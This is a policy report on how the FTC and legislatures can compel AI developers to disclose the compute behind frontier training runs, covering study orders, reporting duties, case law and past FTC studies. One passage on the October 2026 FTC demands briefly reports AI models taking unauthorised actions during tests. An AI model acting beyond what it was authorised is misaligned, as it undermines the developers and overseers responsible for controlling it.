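# Compulsory information-gathering studies and standing reporting duties for frontier AI training runs

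## How governments obtain information about AI training runs

Governments often need facts about an industry that only its companies have. If the companies keep those facts private, a government can compel them to answer questions without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Two instruments for doing this, study orders and standing reporting duties, matter for artificial intelligence. A study order requires its recipients to answer questions for a study of an industry. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for competition and consumer protection, issues such orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. A standing reporting duty is a continuing legal obligation to report at fixed intervals or whenever a defined event occurs. Officials could use both instruments to learn who is training the largest AI models, on which machines and on what scale.

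### The vocabulary of training

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers run the model on large amounts of data and adjust the parameters step by step until the model does well at tasks such as writing text or code. Developers usually begin with one very long run, called pre-training, and then refine the model in further runs.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process. It is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part. People easily confuse this total with the machine's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it performs about 1.9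 × 10^20 operations. Multiplying the operations each chip performs during the run by the number of chips gives roughly the training compute. At the A100's rated speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which several American laws begin to apply, would take about 53,000 chips ten weeks. In practice it would take more chips, since they seldom reach their rated speed.

Chips in these numbers have to work together as a computing cluster, which is a set of networked AI chips able to work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to anything that functions as a single system, even across several sites, although companies mostly put the chips in one large data centre because communication over distance wastes time. A cluster's capacity is measured in operations per second, so rules about clusters need different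 units from rules about training runs.

A compute provider owns or rents out such clusters, and it is often a different company from the developer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development from public evidence, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. The provider may even be a competing developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by xAI. Two companies may therefore hold records of the same run, and a government can question either.

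### Four routes

Officials can learn about a training run in four main ways.

| Route | Who starts it | Must the company answer? | How often it yields data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The developer, sometimes at a government's invitation | No | Whenever the developer chooses | Reputation, sales, good relations with officials |
| Civil investigative demand | An enforcement agency looking into possible law-breaking | Yes | Once per investigation, perhaps with follow-up demands | Evidence for a possible case |
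| Study order | An agency that wants to understand an industry | Yes | Once per study | A picture of the industry |
| Standing reporting duty | A legislature or government, by law or rule | Yes | At fixed intervals or after a set event | A current record for oversight |

Voluntary disclosure is the cheapest of these methods and the easiest to withdraw. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the training compute of its main model in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but withheld the equivalent figure a year later. The current US federal arrangement is also voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The summary in Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly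 creates no compulsory licence. This access also comes late for anyone interested in training, because the main run is over by then.

A civil investigative demand compels its recipient to provide documents, answers or testimony in an investigation of possible law-breaking. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks after confirming it, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, and the agency also planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's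 *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Such an investigation can end in civil penalties, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) noted.

None of these press accounts lists the size of training runs among the subjects. This is unsurprising, because an agency using this route investigates a suspected violation, and training a very large model does not in itself violate consumer law. A demand may produce some figures on compute, but these would not be enough to describe the whole industry.

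The FTC can order companies to provide information for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The commissioners approved the study 3–0 and gave the recipients 45 days to respond. The questions covered the partnership agreements, their effect on product releases and governance, and competition for the inputs that AI requires. The last subject is close to training compute, but the FTC was studying markets and did not ask for a register of training runs. It said that it wanted to improve its internal understanding and that findings from such orders can inform its later actions, so recipients still have some reason for caution.

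Standing reporting duties already exist, but they differ in the information they require. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations. For example, larger developers must submit a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and developers must report any critical safety incident within 15 days. Training compute determines who must report, but the listed obligations do not include disclosing it. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, New York and Illinois have adopted the same 10^26 threshold, while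 the European Union's is 10^25.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to recording the training runs themselves because it requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, went further by requiring companies to tell the government about ongoing and planned development above 10^26 operations. In Congress, duties for frontier developers were still proposals in November 2026, and their scope and timing were uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

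### What outsiders cannot see

Much of this compulsory information-gathering and reporting would be unnecessary if developers published their training compute, but most do not. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on nine questions about the compute behind their flagship models, such as the number of operations, hardware, time and energy used in the final run. The average score was 26 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Google, Amazon, xAI and Alibaba each earned one point out of nine, and the pattern of scores implies that the point was for naming the compute provider.

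Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final run, and both scored 100 per cent. Their models are comparatively small: IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers of the models that probably used the most compute reveal the least. A company's place in the index partly reflects how much effort it put into answering, but OpenAI scored zero despite submitting a report, which is hard to attribute to a shortage of staff time. The scores are for flagship models from the first half of 2025 and do not cover the models of 2026.

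Less is publicly known about training runs in 2026. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP; xAI released the model in July 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but no developer has published such a figure. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data from after early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose developers do not release the parameters.

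The gap may exist because developers carried out much larger runs without disclosing them, or because they used the chips for something else. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies that use a lot of compute to test training methods before committing to a long run, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments of this kind. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, but developers could resolve the question by each disclosing a single number.

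Independent researchers can learn more about hardware, because chips and power stations leave traces. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* draws on chip sales to report that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Dividing the total among developers is harder. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Using the method in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI converts such figures into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its 90 per cent interval for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it splits its chips between its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other services.

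Even an exact figure for capacity would not reveal what training runs took place. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users, and a million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Other legal processes sometimes bring out some of the missing information. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute in the documents for their January 2026 stock-market listings in Hong Kong, and Epoch AI took its figures from those documents.

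### What officials would do with the figures

The simplest use of this information is to count the models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. An office that must examine every such model would need far more staff for 80 than for 10. The projection is also based on publicly known models, so it leaves out any that a developer has never revealed and includes the rest only on release, some time after training. Even then, estimators have to guess how much compute was used. To judge whether a video model had passed 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked at how users rated its output and what computing resources its developer had.

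Officials would also get some warning of jumps in capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities. Developers can estimate the compute before a run begins. If a government learned of a planned run ten times larger than any previous one, it could expect a more capable model and have testers ready when training ended, though it would not know which new abilities to look for. The same reports would help lawmakers decide where to set a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Sastry and colleagues group such uses under "visibility" and propose reports from cloud companies as well as developers. Officials could then check a developer's figure against a cloud company's records, and Heim and Koessler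 argue that this need not expose proprietary details.

A serious objection is that the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of a model's danger. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, Transformer reports. Sastry and his co-authors concede that a narrow model trained with little compute may still have dangerous abilities. Refinement after pre-training weakens the link further, because it could make a model much more capable while hardly changing the figure reported to the government. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such refinement can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning, which is one part of this refinement, usually added only about 1 per cent to the total compute.

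Heim and Koessler accept most of this and defend compute only as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That seems right but incomplete, because the case for and against thresholds depends on how much the filter lets through. The doubt is a weaker objection to collecting the figures than to relying on them alone, since without them officials will struggle to find out how well a run's size predicts danger.

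The figures also go out of date quickly. With growth of five times a year, an accurate figure for the largest training run could be five times too low a year later. A government can use a study order to ask probing questions about contracts, costs and plans, but it gets the answers only once, for the period the questions cover. Under a standing reporting duty, companies usually provide less information each time but must keep the record current.

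## The FTC study order: legal power, procedure and limits

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) is two sentences long. The first lets the agency's commissioners order companies to file reports or answer specific questions in writing. The second lets them require answers under oath and set a reasonable deadline, which they may extend. Neither sentence requires the commissioners to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

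### The wording of Section 6(b)

The power covers "persons, partnerships, and corporations" whose business affects commerce, though until the 1970s it covered only corporations. The Commission may address a single one or a whole class of them, so an order about training runs could go to developers, compute providers or both. It is less clear whether the power covers charities, because the FTC Act defines a corporation as a body that does business for its own profit or that of its members. This matters little for the largest training runs, whose developers operate through ordinary companies. The FTC's 2025 study order to OpenAI, for example, was addressed to OpenAI OpCo, LLC and not to the nonprofit that controlled it.

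The FTC may ask about a company's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management, and its relations with other companies and individuals. The amount of compute in a training run would count as business or practices, and a cloud contract as a relation with another company. Section 6(b) does not mention plans, but in 2024 the FTC asked about possible sales growth and expansion into new markets, so it evidently thinks it may ask about the future. A question about training runs that a developer intends to start next year would depend on the same interpretation.

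Banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers (transport and telephone companies, for example) are exempt. But under a proviso at the end of Section 6, the FTC may still question an exempt business when it needs the answers to investigate an industry other than banking or carriage. On that wording, it could ask a bank about loans to data-centre builders as part of a study of AI developers. Insurance has stronger protection, because the FTC may study it only if a majority of the commerce committee in either the House or the Senate asks, and that permission expires at the end of the Congress.

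The clause also allows "annual or special, or both annual and special" reports, and annual reports come close to a standing reporting duty. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the leading case on Section 6(b), the U.S. Supreme Court described annual reports as recurrent and fairly standardised, and special reports as a way to get information that the annual ones omit. The FTC could therefore order the same developers to report their training compute every year without a new law. It could probably ask more often than that, because another part of Section 6 refers to quarterly financial reports that the FTC required under this clause.

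The FTC has mainly used the power for one-off studies in recent decades, but the Court held in *Morton Salt* that an agency does not forfeit a power by leaving it unused. It is less clear that the FTC can require reports triggered by an event, such as the start of a training run. The clause does not name such reports, so the FTC would have to defend each one as a special report. Congress can also restrict the power, as it did in 1980 with the FTC's Line of Business reports, an annual programme that many companies had fought in court.

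### From vote to publication

A study begins when the commissioners vote for a resolution that defines its subject and authorises compulsory questions. They also vote on the orders themselves. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to approve its most recent AI study, on chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Two of the three commissioners issued separate statements. The seven orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders reached six corporate groups. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' attention, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

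The FTC then serves the orders, which starts the response period. Recipients had 45 days in both 2024 and 2025. Their lawyers usually spend part of this time negotiating with FTC staff over what the questions mean, which years they cover and whether some answers can come later. An order on training runs would leave plenty to negotiate, because the amount of work depends heavily on whether the order counts the experiments that come before a long run.

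A company that challenges a study order in court without first objecting to the FTC is unlikely to succeed. In *Morton Salt* the Court refused to consider whether an order was excessive because the companies had never asked the FTC to change it. It expected them to raise objections with the agency first and to bring evidence of the cost. Recipients of subpoenas and civil investigative demands can object formally by filing a petition to limit or quash, which the full Commission decides, according to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers.

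Once the answers arrive, staff check them, ask for missing material and look for patterns across companies. This work has taken from about a year to several years. The Commission may then publish whatever it considers in the public interest and may recommend new laws to Congress. It does not have to publish anything, and it must not reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information. A study of training runs could therefore inform officials well but give the public only totals and ranges.

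### The ten-person rule

The number of recipients affects how soon a study can start. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. OMB's regulations count everyone the agency approaches within twelve months, so the FTC could not avoid the rule by sending nine orders in March and nine more in June.

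The Act exempts investigations of particular people or companies but, apart from some antitrust demands, expressly covers general investigations of a category of companies or an entire industry. Most Section 6(b) studies are general investigations of this kind. The distinction follows from the Act's aim of limiting the total paperwork that the government imposes, since a questionnaire for a whole industry can create far more paperwork than questions to one suspect.

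Clearance begins with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agency describes the questions and publishes a burden estimate, the hours and money it expects respondents to spend answering. The public has 60 days to comment. The agency then revises the questions, submits them to OMB and publishes a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comment. OMB has up to 60 days to decide. If it approves, it issues a control number that lasts at most three years. Without a valid number, the agency can't penalise anyone for refusing to answer. Unlike ordinary departments, independent commissions such as the FTC may override OMB's refusal by majority vote if they give their reasons.

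The two comment periods alone take 90 days, twice as long as the companies had to answer the 2024 orders. Every recipient also learns from them in advance what the FTC wants to know. The 2024 AI study had five recipients and the 2025 study had seven, so both stayed below ten.

Keeping a study of training runs below ten companies would be harder. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon make seven, and adding Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia would make ten. The FTC could put different questions to developers and compute providers, but officials can check one company's figure against another's only if both report on the same thing. A study of nine companies also cannot show how many smaller developers are approaching a compute threshold. In addition, OMB's regulations presume that questions to all or most of an industry involve ten or more persons, even if the industry is small.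 The FTC could presumably rebut this if it had a reliable list of eight frontier developers. An agency that creates a standing duty by general rule cannot make that argument, because the regulations treat the duty as reaching ten or more persons however few companies it binds.

### What happens when a company refuses

The *Morton Salt* case shows how enforcement works. The FTC had ordered Morton Salt, International Salt, eighteen other producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and an appeals court had backed the order. In September 1947 the FTC used Section 6(b) to find out whether they were still obeying. It gave them 30 days to report their prices and terms of sale since January 1944, and the freight rates used to calculate delivered prices. The association and some producers answered satisfactorily. Morton and International replied that they had complied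 before and doubted that the FTC could ask again.

The FTC Act provides two remedies when a company doesn't answer. Under Section 10, the agency sends a notice of default, and if the company still hasn't answered after 30 days, it owes a penalty for each further day. The daily rate was $100 in 1950, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to several hundred dollars. Even at $1,000 a day, a year's refusal would cost $365,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The second remedy is more serious, because under Section 9 the government can ask a federal court to order the company to report, and anyone who defies the court risks contempt fines that a judge can set much higher. Section 10 also makes it a crime to make wilfully false statements in a required report.

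A determined company can delay its answers by going to court. The Supreme Court ruled in the FTC's favour in February 1950, almost two and a half years after the agency sent its order. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would become about fifty times larger over such a period. Answers about the training runs of 2026 would therefore be mostly out of date by 2029, whereas salt prices from 1947 were still useful evidence in 1950. But few companies have wanted to fight a regulator publicly in court over a study, and most disputes end in negotiation.

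Judges apply a lenient test when such a dispute reaches them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an order is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. It drew on *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), which read the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches as guarding company records mainly against demands that are too broad or vague. The government does not have to show probable cause, the well-founded suspicion that police need for a search warrant.

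An order about training compute should pass without much trouble if its drafters define a training run, state the compute threshold and name the period. Relevance depends on the study's declared subject. Questions about compute fit into a study of competition for AI chips or of whether companies describe their products honestly. A study of military risk would be easier to challenge, because national security is not one of the FTC's main duties. The Court said the information could be used for any purpose "within the duties of the Commission", and a company could argue that an inquiry for another department's benefit falls outside those duties.

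The Court also left some limits undefined. One salt company warned that if it lost, the FTC could order car makers to file automobiles as reports. The justices answered that the power stops well short of that. The companies also complained that the government might delay its lawsuit while the daily penalties accumulated. The Court did not need to decide this point, but it suggested that judges would have some power to respond if officials delayed on purpose to avoid a ruling.

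### The October 2026 demands, and the use of answers in a case

The civil investigative demands that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 rest on a different section of the same Act. By law, each demand must state the conduct under investigation and the legal provision that it may violate. These demands concern consumer protection. The News International reports that they focus on whether the two companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour by their models, such as unauthorised actions during tests. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC also wants marketing materials and plans to send demands to other AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that the FTC demanded testimony later that month from Anthropic's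 leaders and from people at other companies, which the FTC did not name.

Such demands go into more detail about one company than a study order normally does, and the ten-person rule doesn't apply to them because they are part of investigations of particular companies. But the stated violation limits what the FTC can reasonably ask, so a question about training compute that would be routine in a study may not be relevant.

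A company's answers to an FTC study can support a later enforcement case. The salt producers argued that Congress meant Section 6 for general economic surveys only. The Court accepted that Congress had expected the information to be used mostly in reports to the President, Congress or the Attorney General, but found nothing to prevent the FTC from using it in enforcement. It thought it would be odd to make an agency ignore what it already knew while carrying out half its duties. Under the current text of Section 6, the FTC also passes evidence of possible federal crimes to the Attorney General. Corporations cannot refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, because that right belongs to individuals.

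In less than three years, OpenAI has received two study orders and a civil investigative demand, and Anthropic has received one of each. There is no public evidence that their earlier answers prompted the October demands, and the subjects differ. Still, a careful lawyer at either company would draft the next study response with a lawsuit in mind. That probably makes the answers shorter and more guarded, and so less useful for understanding the industry. Congress could remove the risk with a use restriction, a rule that limits the purposes for which an agency may use what companies report. It did this for the Line of Business data, which the FTC may use only for statistics.

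### Fishing expeditions

The salt producers called the order a "fishing expedition", echoing a long-standing complaint by companies that agencies demand information in the hope of finding something wrong. The Court was willing to assume that they were right, but still upheld the order. It reasoned that judges may not conduct such searches because the Constitution limits them to deciding actual disputes, whereas an agency is closer to a grand jury, the panel of citizens that may investigate on suspicion or simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. An agency could therefore question a corporation even if its only motive was "official curiosity".

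The producers were already under a court decree for past violations, so the FTC had a particular reason to check on them. A developer with a clean record could argue that the Court's broader remarks went further than the case required.

The argument would probably fail, because the purpose of a study is to find out what officials do not yet know, and requiring prior suspicion would make such studies impossible. Recipients would still be protected from demands so broad, or so remote from the subject, that no reasonable inquiry could require them.

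### Politically chosen targets

A more pressing worry is that officials will target recipients because of their opinions. *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault* (Sullum, 2026) makes this charge about a civil investigative demand that the FTC sent in May 2025 to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. The group had reported in 2023 that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. The FTC said it was investigating unlawful advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for protected speech.

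The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that ruling, but two of three judges refused in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). To prove retaliation, a recipient must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Only causation was in dispute. The majority relied on hostile remarks by people FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had hired, Ferguson's own promises to confront "the radical left", and the breadth of the demand. The FTC had also left out the legally required statement of the suspected violation. Judge Walker dissented, noting that the agency had sent seventeen demands in the same investigation and that the 2023 article did not mention the FTC.

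The majority called the facts unique and its ruling preliminary, and no final judgment followed. The FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, three days after the appeals court heard argument, and Media Matters dropped its case on 4 May, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) records. In the settlement, the FTC promised never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand. NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, is still pursuing a similar claim. Perlman's *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe* (2026) reports the FTC's reply that a withdrawn demand does no irreparable harm. The appeals court heard NewsGuard's case in October 2026.

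These disputes also changed the point at which a recipient can go to court. The general rule is that a recipient must wait until the government sues. It comes from a 1927 case about monthly reports that the FTC had demanded from coal and steel companies. The D.C. Circuit allowed Media Matters to sue first because the demand was already discouraging its reporting and its partners. In spring 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously recognised in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that subpoenas can cause First Amendment harm, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation notes. An AI developer that objects only to the cost of answering would still have to wait for the government to sue.

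A study order is open to the same abuse, and its recipients are not given a stated suspicion to contest. The unanimous votes on the two AI studies are only limited reassurance, because all three commissioners were Democrats in 2024 and all three were Republicans in 2025. Selecting recipients by a published rule, such as including every company above a compute threshold, would be a better safeguard because companies could check why they were included or left out.

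### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also restricts the government's power to make people speak, an issue that *Morton Salt* did not address. Courts have been more willing to let the government require factual reports to a regulator than statements to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its positions to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the regulator would see them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The court saw those reports as compelled opinions on controversial subjects.

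A study order can be open to legal challenge even if the FTC keeps the answers confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately disclose their major donors to the state, because the state collected far more names than it needed and donors might fear exposure. A study order that asked for a developer's correspondence with critics or campaign groups could face the same objection. The number of operations in a training run reveals no one's opinions or associations, so it is among the legally safest things the FTC could ask for. Asking how dangerous a developer believes its own model to be is riskier, especially if the FTC intends to publish the answers.

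## What compulsory studies have found, and what they cannot show

The FTC has used Section 6(b) twice to study AI companies, but it did not ask in either study how many operations a training run took. The studies are still a good guide to what an order about training runs would produce, because the FTC sent orders to many of the same companies and asked for similar records. A better model for counting things across an industry is an older FTC study of companies that buy patents to demand payment for them.

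### The partnership study

The FTC's January 2024 orders covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. According to press reports and company statements, the investments were $13.75 billion, $8 billion and $2.55 billion respectively. The FTC picked these deals because they appeared to be the largest of their kind. It sent orders to both sides of each deal, with Alphabet answering for Google, so staff could compare two accounts of the same agreement.

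Each company had to hand over every agreement behind its deal and explain why it made the deal. It also had to produce documents showing how far it could influence its partner's decisions on products, prices and staff, and whether it held seats on the partner's board. The FTC asked for analyses senior managers had used to judge the deal's effect on competition, and for their papers since January 2022 on exclusive rights, privileged access and the company's willingness to sell computing to others. Each company also had to supply whatever it had told other governments on these subjects, since British, French and EU authorities were examining some of the same deals. Nearly all of this was in existing documents, so the companies had little to calculate.

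Respondents were still sending material to the FTC in September 2024. The agency's technology staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. Staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies significant equity in the developers and some rights to share in revenue. Some respondents recognised that a cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright, while others were less receptive to the idea.

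Control rights varied more. At least one deal let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. At least one deal required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before offering it on the partner's cloud.

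The agreements also committed the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, which staff called circular spending. According to press reports, Anthropic promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. One cloud company had publicly claimed that its investment and the spending commitment were separate. In internal papers, however, more than one respondent appeared to see the two as linked, and one cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the deal. A voluntary questionnaire would probably have produced only the public claim that the two were separate.

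Staff found that some of the developers' discounts on computing were much larger than some advertised discounts. Microsoft had also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which it announced in 2020. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts for training. Staff did not know whether that had changed by publication.

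The deals also gave the cloud companies insight into their partners' businesses. At least one received weekly figures on its partner's revenue trend, and one valued its deal for helping it predict several years of demand for AI infrastructure. If ordered to report on training runs, a compute provider with that much insight could answer some questions about a developer's plans as well as its past compute use.

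### What the public could read

Officials learned much more from the study than the public did. To protect confidential information, the FTC blacked out names, prices and whole passages, and staff often attributed a practice to "at least one" partnership. With only three partnerships in the study, almost any extra detail would have identified the companies. The exact sums in the published report, including investments and spending commitments, come from press reports and company announcements. The report gives no model's training compute, though the respondents' files probably contained enough to estimate some of it.

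In a chapter on possible effects, staff also suggested that a cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing, that the agreements could make it harder for developers to change providers, and that cloud companies might use what they learned from partners to build competing models. They presented these as subjects to watch, and said that a proper analysis of competition would need evidence from companies outside the study. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious in the agency's announcement, saying that the report showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

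Two commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from that chapter. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that a quick and narrow study may have been right for a fast-moving industry. But he argued that a study of three deals among five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, or even about the deals themselves. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with great scepticism. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns and described the evidence as snapshots. She suggested a future study might examine whether agreements between such companies lead to products that restrict free speech.

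Ferguson's objection is strong where it concerns effects but much weaker against the findings about contracts, because an exclusivity clause is a fact about a deal however few deals the FTC examined. His advice to skip the chapter goes too far, since a list of open questions is useful to whoever designs the next study. But Khan's summary shows how easily officials can present a hedged possibility as a finding.

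### The chatbot study

In the second AI study, the FTC asked for far more measurement. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered questions, some with ten or more parts, for seven companies that offer chatbots capable of acting as companions. It covers the period from January 2022 until each company has fully answered. Companies must report users and revenue by month and age group. They must also report the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of the time people spend on each product, which would show whether a small group uses it very heavily.

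The FTC also asks which safeguards the companies considered before and after release, and why they rejected any of them. It requests user complaints and documents about concerns that employees raised. One question covers the data and methods used to train the underlying model, but none covers the compute.

The order includes several pages of definitions, which make companies' answers easier to compare. It defines a child as under 13, a teen as 13 to 17 and a young adult as 18 to 24. But the FTC let each company define a chat session and asked only that it report its definition. If one company starts a new session after ten minutes of inactivity and another after an hour, their figures for sessions per day will differ even if people use the two products in the same way. An order about training runs would face the same problem with the word "run", since one developer may count a restarted run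 as new and another may not.

Some of the instructions would work unchanged in such an order. A company official must swear to the answers. If a company can't answer fully, it must give what it has and explain what is missing and why. Within 14 days it must also tell the FTC which questions it can't answer from its own records and who holds the information. A developer that used rented chips would therefore have to name the compute provider if only the provider had the usage logs.

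The company also doesn't have to collect information from separately incorporated subsidiaries unless it already has access to that information, which may be why Instagram received its own order alongside Meta. Anyone designing a study of training runs would need to take similar care in choosing which company within a group to address.

The FTC had not published its findings by late June 2026, more than nine months after the orders, and no report appears to have come out since. Ferguson, by then chairman, said the study could give evidence to lawmakers who had been relying on anecdotes and prominent incidents, according to Miller and Swift's *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (2026). He also expected it to inform the agency's enforcement strategy. So far, the study shows what the FTC can ask, but not how well the companies answered.

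### Counting what outsiders cannot see

The FTC's most complete measurement study is *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016). Patent assertion entities are companies that acquire patents from others and make money by asserting them against alleged infringers. Critics called them trolls and accused them of suing over weak claims to extract quick settlements. Court records showed how often they sued, but the payments were confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the lawsuits brought in.

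The FTC planned to question about 25 of these companies, well above the ten-person limit, and went through clearance at the White House budget office. Twenty-two provided data for 2009 to 2014 on themselves and more than 2,500 affiliates and related entities. The FTC found two quite different types of business. One group, which it called litigation companies, usually sued first and then settled. They filed 96 per cent of the lawsuits in the study and granted 91 per cent of the licences, but earned only 20 per cent of the revenue, about $800 million. Portfolio companies raised capital, bought large collections of patents and negotiated licences often worth more than $1 million. They earned the other 80 per cent, about $3.2 billion, from 9 per cent of the licences.

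Among the litigation companies, 93 per cent of licences followed a lawsuit, compared with 29 per cent among the portfolio companies. The FTC also found that 77 per cent of the litigation companies' licences brought in less than $300,000, roughly the least a defendant could expect to spend on the early stages of a patent case. It concluded that this was consistent with nuisance litigation, in which defendants settle because it costs less than winning the case.

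No outsider could have produced these figures, and they changed the argument by showing that most of the money came from companies that seldom sued. However, the FTC did not choose the companies at random, so the percentages describe only those 22. The figures also cannot show whether the lawsuits discouraged invention. Training runs are a close parallel, because outsiders can see released models, as they could see the lawsuits, but unreleased models and experiments stay private, as the licences did.

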